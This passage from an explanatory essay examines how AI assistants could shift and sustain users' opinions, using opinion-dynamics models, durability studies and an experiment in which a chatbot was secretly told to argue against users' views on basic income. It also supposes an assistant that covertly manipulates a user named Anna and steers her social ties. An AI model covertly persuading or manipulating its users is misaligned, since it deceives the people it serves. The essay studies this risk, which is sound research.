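The last part, $(1-m)(\nu - \bar{x}(0))$, is the average change from editing everyone's original opinion once, and the fraction is how much the network multiplies that change. If the AI moves each text a tenth of the way to its own position ($m = 0.9$), the network multiplies the change by 4.7 when stubbornness is 0.1, by 1.9 when it is 0.3, and by 0.9 when it is 0.5. At 0.5, the final shift is therefore smaller than the change from a single edit.

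Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran a simulation on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, basing the AI's edits on how Google's Gemma 3 model had changed real posts. When 60% of users had the AI edit their posts about abortion, the average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the one-off change. The effect was strongest when users were not very stubborn and almost evenly divided. The users' behavior was simulated, so the result depends on the model and doesn't measure how much real users would change.

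Editing matters for Anna because it can weaken her anchors. Suppose she and her friends talk to the assistant no more than in the second example, but her friends read the assistant's summaries of the newspaper, which make its position appear to be 0.1 instead of 0. Their opinion becomes $F = 0.5A + 0.05$, and hers rises from 0.33 to 0.40. The newspaper hasn't changed its position, and her friends may believe they are still relying on an independent source.

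The designer of such a feature can change the invisible neighbour's position. Tsirtsis and colleagues gave Grok 78 posts about abortion, using the instructions that the social network X has published for its "Explain this post" feature. Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. When the researchers removed an instruction to challenge mainstream narratives, the bias was no longer statistically significant. Such a bias can occur without anyone intending it, and a designer who wanted it would need to add only one sentence to the instructions.

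### How well the models fit real opinions

Averaging models work fairly well in small groups that discuss a question briefly. Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Mathematical Structures in Group Decision-Making on Resource Allocation Distributions*, asked 80 people in 23 groups to agree on how to divide a diet for a voyage to Hawaii between carbohydrates, protein and fat. They measured how much weight members gave each other instead of choosing the weights that fitted best. The Friedkin-Johnsen model's predictions correlated at 0.978 with people's final positions and 0.829 with the changes in their positions. The second correlation is better evidence that people were averaging, because the instructions set a different permitted range for each nutrient, and even a rough guess within those ranges would have correlated highly with the final positions.

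The improvement over a simple forecast was smaller in the online experiment reported in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues, 2016). The 861 participants estimated the proportions of colours in a picture or the number of objects in it, then revised their answers twice after seeing other people's. An averaging model with the same weights for everyone reduced prediction error by 31% in the colour task and 18% in the counting task, compared with assuming that nobody would change their answer. Most people gave more weight to their own answer than to the group's average.

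Vande Kerckhove and colleagues estimated that more than two-thirds of the remaining error came from unpredictability in how people revise their answers, which no model could remove. They cite earlier research in which people gave different answers when asked the same question twice. $w_t$ may therefore partly reflect variation in how Anna answers rather than weekly drift in her opinion. Her underlying opinion might then be steadier than her replies, and an assistant that responded to every variation would waste much of its effort.

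People may also follow the most popular opinion rather than the average. If five people say 0 and five say 100, an averaging model predicts a move towards 50, a view that nobody holds. *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* (Denton, Feldman and Johannemann, 2026) compared the two ideas in experiments where about 1,400 people estimated correlations in scatter plots, most of them after seeing up to three other answers. A model in which people tend to adopt an answer from a cluster of similar ones often fitted their revisions better than averaging did, although this depended partly on how the researchers measured fit.

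Under averaging, an assistant with a weight of 0.2 always has some effect on Anna, even if none of her friends agree with it. Under conformity, she would usually ignore it if all her friends agreed with each other, but she might switch to its side completely once a few of them had joined it. In simulations by Denton and colleagues, conformity often moved a group's average away from the middle faster than averaging did, and it left the group more divided.

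These experiments lasted minutes or hours and mostly used questions that people had no strong views on, so they don't test the long-run results about fixed sources. They also don't show whether the weights stay constant. Anna might give the assistant less weight after catching it in a lie, or more after a year of good advice, and either would change every final opinion in the examples.

Other opinion models have performed badly over periods of years. In *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026) tested four models on six measures from the European Social Survey, including British attitudes to immigration and Finnish satisfaction with democracy. They chose measures that had changed noticeably between survey rounds, which are usually two years apart. They fitted the models to the earlier rounds and used them to predict each later round from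 the one before. None consistently did better than a forecast of no change, and most of the fitted models predicted that people would hardly influence each other. The same procedure usually worked on artificial data generated by the models themselves if opinions changed enough, so the method alone doesn't explain the failure.

The DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models were not among the four, and they might have done better. But the result is a reason to treat the numbers for Anna and her friends as a guide to which conditions matter rather than as forecasts. The survey also interviews different people in each round, so large changes in individuals could cancel out in the national figures. The opinions of someone like Anna may therefore be drifting a good deal even when national opinion looks stable.

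## How long changed beliefs last and how surroundings affect this

If Anna loses a tenth of any remaining effect each week, as in the simplest model, almost nothing of an early influence is left after a year. Researchers measure how fast real effects fade by surveying people again days or months after contact ends and comparing them with a control group. Some effects disappear within a week, while others show no clear decline after three months.

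### Advertisements and conversations about politics

The effect of campaign advertising fades very quickly. Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, used a survey that interviewed about 12,000 Americans between 1 September and election day in 2000, with a fresh sample each day. They matched each person's choice between George W. Bush and Al Gore with the advertisements that local television had shown over the previous six weeks. Per viewing, advertisements from the day of the interview had 38 times as much effect as older ones. Half of the effect disappeared in about four days.

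Nobody assigned the advertising at random, so other events on the same days might explain part of the pattern. Two checks make this less likely. The advertisements had no detectable effect on the 7% of people who said they never watched television news. County election results showed the same pattern as the survey, with advertisements from the day before the election having about 28 times the effect of earlier ones. These results also show that opinions that would have faded within days still determined some people's votes.

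In races for governor, the Senate and the House in 2006, advertising had about five times as much immediate effect, but its half-life was only one to two days. Hill and colleagues found no sign of it after about five days, although few of these campaigns had advertised early enough to test for a longer effect. They conclude that advertising in such races can win votes only temporarily. Their example is Meg Whitman, who outspent Jerry Brown by $140 million to $25 million in the 2010 race for governor of California. She spent most of the money on summer advertising, led until mid-September and lost. The political scientists Kalla and Broockman likewise warn that voters have often forgotten early persuasion by election day.

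People seem to lose most of the effect of presidential advertising quickly and the rest slowly. Hill and colleagues estimate that between 5% and 10% of the effect survived for six weeks. If people lost the same share every day, a half-life of four days would leave 30% after one week and 0.07% after six. The estimated half-life depends heavily on which curve one fits, ranging from two to eleven days, but curves that fall quickly at first and then slowly fitted the presidential data best.

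The effects of conversations with AI systems last longer. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes two papers with experiments in four countries, in which chatbots often immediately moved opposition voters by 10 percentage points or more. One of the teams, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, also measured how much of the effect lasted. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with an AI system for about nine minutes on average. A month later, those who had talked to GPT-4o retained 36% of the effect of their first conversation and 42% of the effect of their second.

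*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest follow-up so far. After five to ten months, people retained 14% of the AI's effect, with a plausible range from about 3% to 26%, and 5% of the human persuaders' effect, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had thought the AI's effect might fade faster than the humans' because its long, rapid messages gave people less chance to think critically about its claims, but they found no sign of this. They hadn't registered the follow-up in advance, so it deserves a little less confidence than their main results.

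Together, these experiments suggest the same pattern as the advertising study. If people lost 60% of an effect every month, only about a hundredth of 1% would remain after ten months, and not 14%. A curve with a fast part and a slow part fits much better:

$$R(t) = 0.75 \times 0.69^t + 0.25 \times 0.987^t$$

Here $R(t)$ is the share of the effect that remains after $t$ weeks. Three-quarters of the effect shrinks by 31% a week, and the other quarter by 1.3% a week. On this curve, 39% of the effect remains after a month and 14% after ten months. The exact numbers mean little, because many other curves would fit the two measurements equally well, and the measurements come from different experiments with different AI systems. But on this curve a 10-point push would leave 1.3 points after a year, about thirty times as much as in the simplest model.

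### Changes that lasted for months

Some brief conversations have had much more durable effects. In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) worked with volunteers and staff from two campaign groups who went door to door in Miami and talked with voters for about ten minutes each. The canvassers told voters that they might have to decide whether to keep a local law protecting transgender people from discrimination. They asked for the voters' views, showed them a video with arguments on both sides, and asked about a time when someone had judged them for being different. Then they encouraged the voters to see how this experience might resemble a transgender person's.

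Of the 1,825 voters in the experiment, 501 came to the door. Roughly half of the households were randomly assigned a conversation about recycling, as a control group. Broockman and Kalla presented their follow-up surveys as part of an unrelated study and included dozens of questions on other subjects, so participants had little reason to connect them with the visit. The conversation about transgender people made voters about 10 points warmer towards them on a 100-point scale. These voters were still more accepting than the control group after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months, with no clear decline.

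In the same experiment, the effect of canvassing outlasted that of an attack advertisement shown to the same people. Participants watched the advertisement, which used hostile stereotypes of transgender people, during the six-week survey. Support for the law fell in both groups, but the canvassed voters stayed 0.40 points ahead on a scale from −3 to +3. By the three-month survey, the advertisement's effect had disappeared, and the canvassed voters were still 0.30 points ahead.

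Broockman and Kalla invited more than 68,000 registered voters to take the first survey and fewer than 3% did, so the participants were unusual. Broockman also told Inverse, in *Talking to Bigots Temporarily Cures Bigotry*, that there were no data on their opinions beyond three months.

AI systems have also produced lasting changes. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it for three rounds, which took about eight minutes, while a control group discussed something unrelated. In the first of two experiments, the conversation reduced belief by 16.8 points out of 100 compared with the control group. Belief had hardly changed again after ten days or two months, with an estimated change at two months of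 0.03 points, give or take just over two points. Even if the 14% who dropped out had all gone back to their original beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

These figures come from the original version of the paper, which contained data errors. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the team had applied its exclusion rules for participants inconsistently and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The correction still reports that belief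 fell by about 20% and that the drop lasted for two months, so the errors do not seem to have created the effect.

Two smaller studies also found changes that lasted two weeks, but their evidence is weaker. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested, with 400 participants, whether a dialogue with an AI could make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. The estimated effect was the same size two weeks later as at the end of the dialogue, but the estimate is imprecise enough that nearly half of the effect could have disappeared. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's influence on moral judgements was still present after two weeks and, if anything, had grown. But the study had only about 50 participants, and the two-week result was barely statistically significant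 even after the researchers removed two outliers.

The table compares the main results, including a three-week follow-up in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In that study, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably.

| Influence | Time since contact | Share of the effect left | Source |
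|---|---|---|---|
| Television advertising for president | 6 weeks | 5–10% | Hill and colleagues |
| AI conversation about social media | 3 weeks | 60% | Velez and colleagues |
| AI conversation about British politics | 1 month | 36–42% | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| AI conversation about British policy | 5–10 months | 14% | *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* |
| AI conversation about a conspiracy theory | 2 months | Nearly all | Costello and colleagues |
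| Doorstep conversation about transgender people | 3 months | No clear decline | Broockman and Kalla |

### Why some effects fade and others last

Hill and colleagues explain the difference by how people process a message. Suppose Anna hears that the tram will cost twice as much as planned. She may remember the figure for a while and mention it if someone asks what she thinks of the tram. Once she forgets the figure, her answer returns to what it was. Psychologists call this memory-based processing. Alternatively, she may decide on hearing the cost that she likes the tram a little less, and remember that conclusion. Her opinion can then outlast her memory of the figure. This is called online processing because she updates her opinion as the information arrives.

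Laboratory experiments show that people can judge a candidate either by a running impression that they update with each message, called online processing, or by what they remember at the time. In studies by the political scientist Milton Lodge and colleagues, participants read a list of a fictitious candidate's positions, and their later judgements reflected all of them, including the ones they had forgotten. But when Mitchell spread the positions over several weeks in a 2012 study, each week's new position dominated people's judgements. Real campaigns are more like Mitchell's experiment. If only a minority of people stop to think about each message, we should see a large effect that fades quickly and a small one that lasts, which is what Hill and colleagues found.

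This theory also helps explain why advertising had larger but shorter effects in the less prominent races. People who care little about a contest are easy to persuade because they have few considerations in mind, but they don't store the resulting opinion in memory. In the presidential data, less educated voters likewise reacted more strongly to advertising and returned to their earlier preferences sooner, so a large immediate effect is not good evidence of a lasting one.

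Both conversations with lasting effects required effort from the participants. Broockman and Kalla's canvassers asked voters to recall their own experiences and to say whether the conversation had changed their minds, and Costello and colleagues asked people to write down their evidence before the AI replied to it. Broockman and Kalla chose these techniques because earlier laboratory work linked active thinking with lasting change, but they did not test whether the techniques caused their result.

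Effort can't be the whole explanation. People who discussed British politics with GPT-4o also had to read arguments and reply to them for about nine minutes, yet around 60% of the effect on their opinions was gone after a month. When people discussed a conspiracy theory with GPT-4 Turbo for about eight minutes, the effect barely shrank in two months. The subject may matter more. A conspiracy theory often depends on a few supposed facts, and someone who learns these are wrong may have no reason to believe them again. An opinion about a policy depends partly on values and on how much weight a person gives each consideration, so they can return to their earlier opinion even if they remember every argument.

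The subjects also differ in how often people hear arguments about them afterwards. Someone who stops believing that the Moon landings were fake may go months without meeting anyone who defends the theory, but people keep hearing arguments about taxes and immigration in the news and in conversation. None of these experiments varied the subject, the effort and the later surroundings separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

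Some effects may seem to fade because they were never real. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes the possibility that people first give the answer they think the researchers want and later feel no such pressure. An effect that lasts for months is harder to explain this way, and the researchers who ran the ten-month follow-up cite their result as evidence that participants were not just being polite. But if politeness explains part of the AI's immediate effect, the AI changed fewer minds at first than it appeared to, and people retained more than 14% of the real change.

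The most important missing measurement for manipulation is how long a false belief lasts when nobody corrects it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues persuaded people of conspiracy theories in their 2026 experiments, but they were ethically obliged to correct the false claims straight after the conversation. The two-month result concerns people who gave up a conspiracy theory. Unchallenged false beliefs might last just as long, or they might fade sooner because people can check them against the facts, as Anna can with a claim about the tram's route.

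### What happens when people leave the setting

If later surroundings matter, people whose beliefs change in a new setting should change back when they return to their old one. Broockman and Kalla tested something close to this in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, an experiment they first reported in 2022. They recruited 763 regular viewers of Fox News, the conservative American channel. In September 2020 they paid about 40% of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch its more liberal rival CNN for up to seven hours a week, and used quizzes to check that they had watched.

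After a month, the viewers paid to switch to CNN knew more about subjects it covered heavily. They were about five percentage points more likely than the control group to believe that many people suffer from long Covid, and about seven points more likely to support voting by mail. They also became less confident that Fox would report it if Donald Trump did something wrong. These people had strong political views and knew CNN's reputation, so the result is impressive. But few kept watching CNN once the payments stopped, and about two months later their opinions had largely returned to those of the control group.

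The averaging models predict this reversal. While the payments lasted, CNN was a fixed source with some weight in each viewer's opinion. When its weight fell back to almost zero, Fox and the viewer's friends determined the opinion again. However, the experiment can't show that Fox caused the reversal, because nearly everyone went back to watching Fox. The effects of a month of CNN might have faded even if viewers had then watched no television. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to keep paying some of the viewers to avoid Fox.

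A more extreme case comes from the Korean War, when Chinese officials tried to convert captured American soldiers to communism. The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed returning prisoners in 1953 and described the programme in *The Chinese Indoctrination Program for Prisoners of War* (1956). The captors separated officers from their men, removed anyone who emerged as a leader, withheld letters that might raise morale, and encouraged prisoners to inform on each other. Prisoners had to attend lectures and discuss them in groups, and those who cooperated could get better food and privileges. These measures cut the men off from people and information that supported their old beliefs and exposed them to opposing ones.

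The programme changed few of the prisoners' beliefs for good, although it changed the behaviour of many. Some signed peace petitions, and some made propaganda broadcasts. More than 4,400 Americans came home and 21 refused to, but most of the 21 had left China by the mid-1960s. Given how much effort the captors had put in, Schein judged the programme a failure as an attempt at conversion.

In *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), Schein and two colleagues studied American civilians whom China had imprisoned, and divided successful influence into three stages. "Unfreezing" undermines a person's existing beliefs, "changing" supplies new ones, and "refreezing" fits the new beliefs into the person's character and relationships. Refreezing depends on other people. A prisoner who accepted his guilt could keep that belief as long as guards and cellmates confirmed it every day, but his family at home was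 unlikely to do so.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton reached similar conclusions in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), based on interviews in Hong Kong with 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people who had been through "thought reform". Many of the Westerners had spent years in prison, where cellmates shouted accusations at them for hours and officials made them rewrite their confessions repeatedly. When they arrived in Hong Kong, a few still sounded like converts, and many were confused about what they believed. When Lifton contacted many of the Westerners again three or four years later, most had moved further from what their captors had taught them, though some still suffered from fear and guilt caused by the treatment.

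These studies probably exaggerate how often people recover. A returning soldier who admitted to communist sympathies in 1953 risked a court martial and his neighbours' contempt, so any remaining converts had good reason to keep quiet. Lifton's Chinese interviewees had left the country, which people satisfied with their new beliefs were less likely to do. The methods of persuasion were also crude. Prisoners knew who was trying to change their beliefs and usually hated them for it, while Anna likes her assistant and doesn't know that it is trying to change hers.

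In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, followed recruitment to the Unification Church, a religious movement that critics accused of brainwashing its members. The people she studied were free to leave. More than 1,000 people attended the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90% of them did not join, and most of those who did had left within two years, so fewer than one in twenty attendees were still members by then.

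Barker used these figures to argue against irresistible brainwashing, and they are strong evidence against it. If the workshops could overpower anyone's judgement, far more of the guests would have joined. The figures are weaker evidence against milder forms of manipulation. A church that keeps one guest in twenty-five can still grow if it invites enough guests, and two years is long enough for a member to hand over savings or abandon a degree.

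It is also hard to tell whether leaving caused people to stop believing or the reverse. Members lived and worked with other believers, so if surroundings were enough to preserve a belief, few members should have lost it while they were there. So many left that a supportive setting probably doesn't preserve everyone's beliefs. But the members who stayed chose to, and they may have been the most convinced from the start, so their continued faith doesn't prove that the community maintained it.

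### What happens when people choose a setting that supports the change

The best-known case of lasting change comes from Bennington College, a small women's college in Vermont. In the 1930s most of its students came from wealthy, conservative families, while many of its teachers supported President Roosevelt's New Deal. The psychologist Theodore Newcomb, who taught there, surveyed the students repeatedly from 1935 to 1939 and reported the results in *Personality and Social Change* (1943). In the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students preferred the Republican candidate, Alf Landon, about the same share as among their parents, compared with only about 15% of third- and fourth-year students.

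Newcomb also surveyed some of the same students year after year, and they became more liberal as they went through college. The difference between the year groups therefore can't be explained only by conservatives dropping out or later classes being more conservative. Students who took part in college life and wanted the college's approval tended to change most. Those who stayed conservative were often isolated there or remained especially close to their families. In terms of the averaging models, they gave less weight to the college or more to an anchor outside it.

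Newcomb and three colleagues traced the women again about 25 years later for *Persistence and Change* (1967). Most were still liberal by the standards of their class. In 1960 about 60% of them preferred John F. Kennedy to Richard Nixon, while most women with similar wealth, education and religion preferred Nixon. A third study, *Political Attitudes over the Life Span* (1991) by Duane Alwin, Ronald Cohen and Newcomb, surveyed the women in 1984, when many were about 70. Nearly three-quarters preferred the Democrat, Walter Mondale, to Ronald Reagan, although most women of their age and education supported Reagan.

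No persuasion experiment has come close to such retention. Newcomb's explanation was that the views the women formed in four years of college affected whom they chose to spend time with, and those people then helped to maintain the views for decades. Many of the women had married liberal men, made liberal friends and joined liberal organisations. Those who had left college as liberals but married conservatives were more likely to become conservative again.

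Selection may explain part of this. A woman with firm liberal convictions would be less likely to marry a conservative, and less likely to change her mind whoever she married. Her husband's views could then predict whether hers lasted, even if they had no effect on her. Newcomb's comparison of women who had held similar views at graduation reduces this problem, but a survey can't measure everything that made one woman's convictions firmer than another's.

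Selection may also explain part of the original change. Conservative parents who sent their daughters to a new, experimental college were probably more open-minded than most, and their daughters may have been too. The country had also moved towards Roosevelt, who won 46 of the 48 states in 1936, so some of the students would have become more liberal anywhere. But selection and the national trend do not easily explain why third- and fourth-year students differed so much from first-years in the same election, when the two groups' parents had similar preferences.

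Bennington also differed from the prison camps and the CNN experiment in other ways. Students spent up to four years there, at an age when political views are often unsettled, and most of them enjoyed it. They could check what their teachers told them about the Depression by looking around. Many people would say the students had learned something rather than been manipulated. We therefore can't conclude that a deceptive influence would last for 50 years just because it had the same kind of social support.

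None of these studies changed people's beliefs and then randomly assigned them to surroundings that supported or opposed the new beliefs, so the evidence that surroundings affect whether a change lasts is indirect. Still, the cases are consistent with one another. Surroundings usually undo a change in belief, because most people go back to the friends, family and news sources that helped form their old beliefs. They preserve the change when it is deep enough to affect which friends and sources people choose, which seems to take far more than a conversation.

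An assistant has an advantage over the Chinese camps and CNN because Anna still has it when she goes home. If she keeps using it for her own reasons, it remains part of her surroundings, but only one part. To make her opposition to the tram last without constant effort, it would have to do what Bennington did and lead her to friends, groups and news sources that would maintain her new opinion.

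## Whether repeated AI persuasion adds up in everyday use

An assistant that Anna keeps using can try to persuade her repeatedly. In the simplest model, weekly pushes build up to several times the effect of one if each new push works as well as the first. Most persuasion experiments consist of one conversation, so they can't test this. Velez and colleagues tested it in the summer of 2026. Thousands of people used the same chatbot for weeks, mostly to talk about whatever they liked, and the chatbot tried to change some users' minds about a policy.

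### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

The researchers built their own assistant, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and emailed an invitation to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of these, 4,423 enrolled. For about four weeks they did paid tasks on the platform to get used to it, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Those who already used another assistant could bring a summary of their preferences. Average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

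On 4 August the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of the participants into three groups. For the first group, of 1,422 people, they gave the assistant a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. For the other two groups, which had 1,738 people in total, the assistant behaved normally. The researchers assigned one of these two groups, of 632 people, to have a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income with a separate chatbot during the final survey, and 514 of them took that survey.

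The assistant's hidden instruction was to mention basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations on any subject. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected it to make persuasion easy. Many Americans probably have no firm opinion about it, politicians in both parties have supported similar ideas, and it relates to everyday subjects such as work and money.

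After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved people's views by 0.034 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to 0.069. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert arguments shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the overt conversation shifted them by 21.

Weekly surveys during the eight weeks gave estimates between −0.020 and 0.023 SD, none statistically significant, and the estimates did not clearly rise over time. This is good evidence against a large build-up. The surveys could not reliably detect a small one, because each weekly estimate had a standard error of nearly 0.02 SD. If the effect had climbed steadily from zero to 0.034 SD, they would probably have missed it.

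The assistant also had few chances to argue. People in the covert group held about 65 conversations each, and the assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of them. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had not encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested questions about the economy on the home page. By the end, 40% of the covert group still had not encountered basic income. Even when the assistant mentioned it, it did not always argue the intended side. When it was supposed to oppose basic income, for example, it often began by describing the benefits. On average, each person had only 1.2 conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side.

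Users in the covert group noticed the persuasion, rating the platform 0.13 SD higher than the control group did on "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 SD higher on feeling biased. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it or to recommend it. These differences are small, little more than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. People in the covert group trusted the platform about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, so their doubts had not yet changed their behaviour.

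If an assistant argued more forcefully, its attempts to persuade would be easier to notice. When rating how much a chatbot was trying to persuade them, people scored the overtly persuasive one 1.55 SD higher than one that discussed an unrelated topic. A more forceful assistant might also be less pleasant to use. Velez and colleagues took 437 real messages that had led the assistant to mention basic income and generated openly persuasive replies to them. A program trained to predict which answers users prefer scored the covert replies 0.41 SD higher than the openly persuasive ones.

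### How much of the result fading can explain

The covert arguments may have had little effect because people heard few of them, because each was weak, or because the effects of the early ones had faded by the final survey. Only the last explanation would be evidence that drift protects people.

In some of the results, the effect appears to fade with time. About a quarter of the people who answered the final survey had talked to the assistant in the previous 24 hours about something that gave it an opening to mention basic income. The effect was 0.099 SD in this group, 0.059 SD among people with an opening in the previous seven days, and 0.034 SD overall.

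However, the researchers did not plan these comparisons in advance, and people sorted themselves into the groups by what they chose to talk about. Over the whole period, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 11% of the conversations that gave it an opening, so most people in the 24-hour group had probably heard nothing about it that day. If recent mentions alone explained the larger effect, the views of the few people who heard one would have had to shift at least as much as people's views did after the overt conversation. The 24-hour group had also had more exposure overall. The published estimates imply that about 70% of them had heard the assistant argue its side at some point, compared with about half of all respondents. Fading may have contributed to the pattern, but greater exposure and chance may have too.

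A side experiment from July measured fading more directly. The researchers randomly assigned all 4,423 participants to an assistant that either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account, and paid them to discuss the subject. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 SD, and 0.101 SD remained three weeks later. The effect was 0.06 to 0.08 SD between five and eight weeks after the first survey, and 0.03 SD after nine weeks, too small to distinguish from zero. The longest-lasting effect was that people who had used the favourable version were less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, and about half of that effect remained after eight weeks.

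These figures allow a rough calculation, which Velez and colleagues did not make themselves. If 60% of an effect remains after three weeks and people lose the same share each week, weekly retention is about 0.84, because $0.84^3 \approx 0.6$. The assistant mentioned basic income to the average person in the covert group a little over twice in eight weeks, or about 0.3 times a week. By the end, the total would be

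$$0.3 \times (1 + 0.84 + 0.84^2 + \dots + 0.84^7) \approx 1.4$$

times the effect of a single mention. With no fading at all, it would be only 2.4 times. So the total would have stayed small even if people had retained everything.

Given the margin of error on the decline, retention after three weeks could be anywhere from about 15% to 100%. The figure also comes from a different subject, which people were paid to discuss at some length. The table shows the total at different retention rates, first counting every mention and then counting only the conversations in which the assistant argued the intended side.

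| Share left after three weeks | Weekly retention | Total if every mention counts | Total if only intended arguments count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.53 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 100% | 1 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

If each intended argument had been as effective as the overt conversation, the final effect with 60% retention would have been $0.7 \times 0.36$, or about 0.25 SD, seven times what the researchers measured. With 15% retention, it would still have been about 0.11 SD. Fading alone would bring the total near the measured 0.034 SD only if the effect halved every few days, as the effect of presidential advertising seems to.

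More likely, each covert argument was weak. In a typical conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. With 60% retention, each intended argument would have moved people by about 0.05 SD, around a seventh of the overt conversation's effect.

Velez and colleagues also checked whether people who heard more arguments changed their views more. They used conversations from before the experiment to predict how often each person would give the assistant an opening to make the intended argument. The third of people with the most predicted openings heard it 1.87 times on average, and the third with the fewest heard it 0.78 times, but the effect was no larger in the first group. Repetition could still matter, because the experiment was not precise enough to detect the difference of about 0.03 SD expected if each argument had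 added the same amount.

By the same arithmetic, if an assistant argued its side once a week instead of about once every seven weeks, and each argument still added 0.05 SD, the effect would settle at about 0.3 SD. That is nearly as large as the effect of one overt conversation, and it would last as long as the arguments continued. Someone who crosses a city every morning might well mention her commute to an assistant once a week. But this assumes that the twentieth remark about the tram works as well as the first, and that Anna doesn't become suspicious of an assistant that keeps bringing it up.

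### Elections and influence campaigns

There is little sign outside experiments that AI persuasion works on a large scale. Tadepalli looked for evidence of it after the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising. That is more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections, and 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

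The Republicans then lost badly. Tadepalli argues that if their advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, the Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates most often shown in fake AI videos, won a Senate seat in Texas. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

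This rules out a dramatic effect but not a modest one. By late October, total spending on political advertising had passed $7 billion, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so the known AI-generated advertisements made up less than 3% of it. The true share was probably higher. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that its researchers find these advertisements through news reports, disclaimers and their own monitoring, and miss some. Polls can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to persuasion. And unlike a chatbot, an AI-generated advertisement can't answer a viewer's objections.

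Campaign texts are more like the conversations in experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of candidates used chatbots that could hold thousands of text conversations a day. But few voters reply. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that in a judicial election in Wisconsin, a chatbot texted more than 1.1 million voters whom the organisers had identified as undecided, and a little over 10,000 responded. That is about 0.9%, even lower than the 1.7% in the campaign that Tadepalli cites. If the chatbot had changed the votes of one in ten people who replied, it would have gained about 1,000 votes.

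The cost of reaching people also explains why AI has not transformed campaigning. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The chatbot conversation itself costs very little, but the campaign still has to pay to find someone willing to have it.

Governments that run covert propaganda campaigns have not done much better, at least in the known cases. OpenAI's first report on such campaigns covered five that had used its models. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far propaganda spreads. Tadepalli notes that many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But OpenAI began publishing these reports in 2024, when its models were much weaker. Successful campaigns may also be harder to discover than failed ones, so the known cases could make propaganda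 look less effective than it is.

Anna's assistant already has her attention, but it still has to steer the conversation to the subject it is trying to persuade her about. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, of 250,000 American conversations from the last week of September 2026. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and in about one in 10,000 the user asked for advice on how to vote. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would touch on such a subject roughly every two weeks. But these conversations probably come mostly from people who follow politics closely and are harder to persuade.

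### What builds up over weeks of conversation

Researchers have also followed people who talk to an AI system every day, mostly to see how they come to feel about it. Participants in these trials encounter the AI's manner in every conversation, so they get much more exposure than the covert group did.

The largest of them is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it act more or less eager to form a relationship. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about themselves, while the colder ones were formal and distant. In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation and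 answered the final questions a month later.

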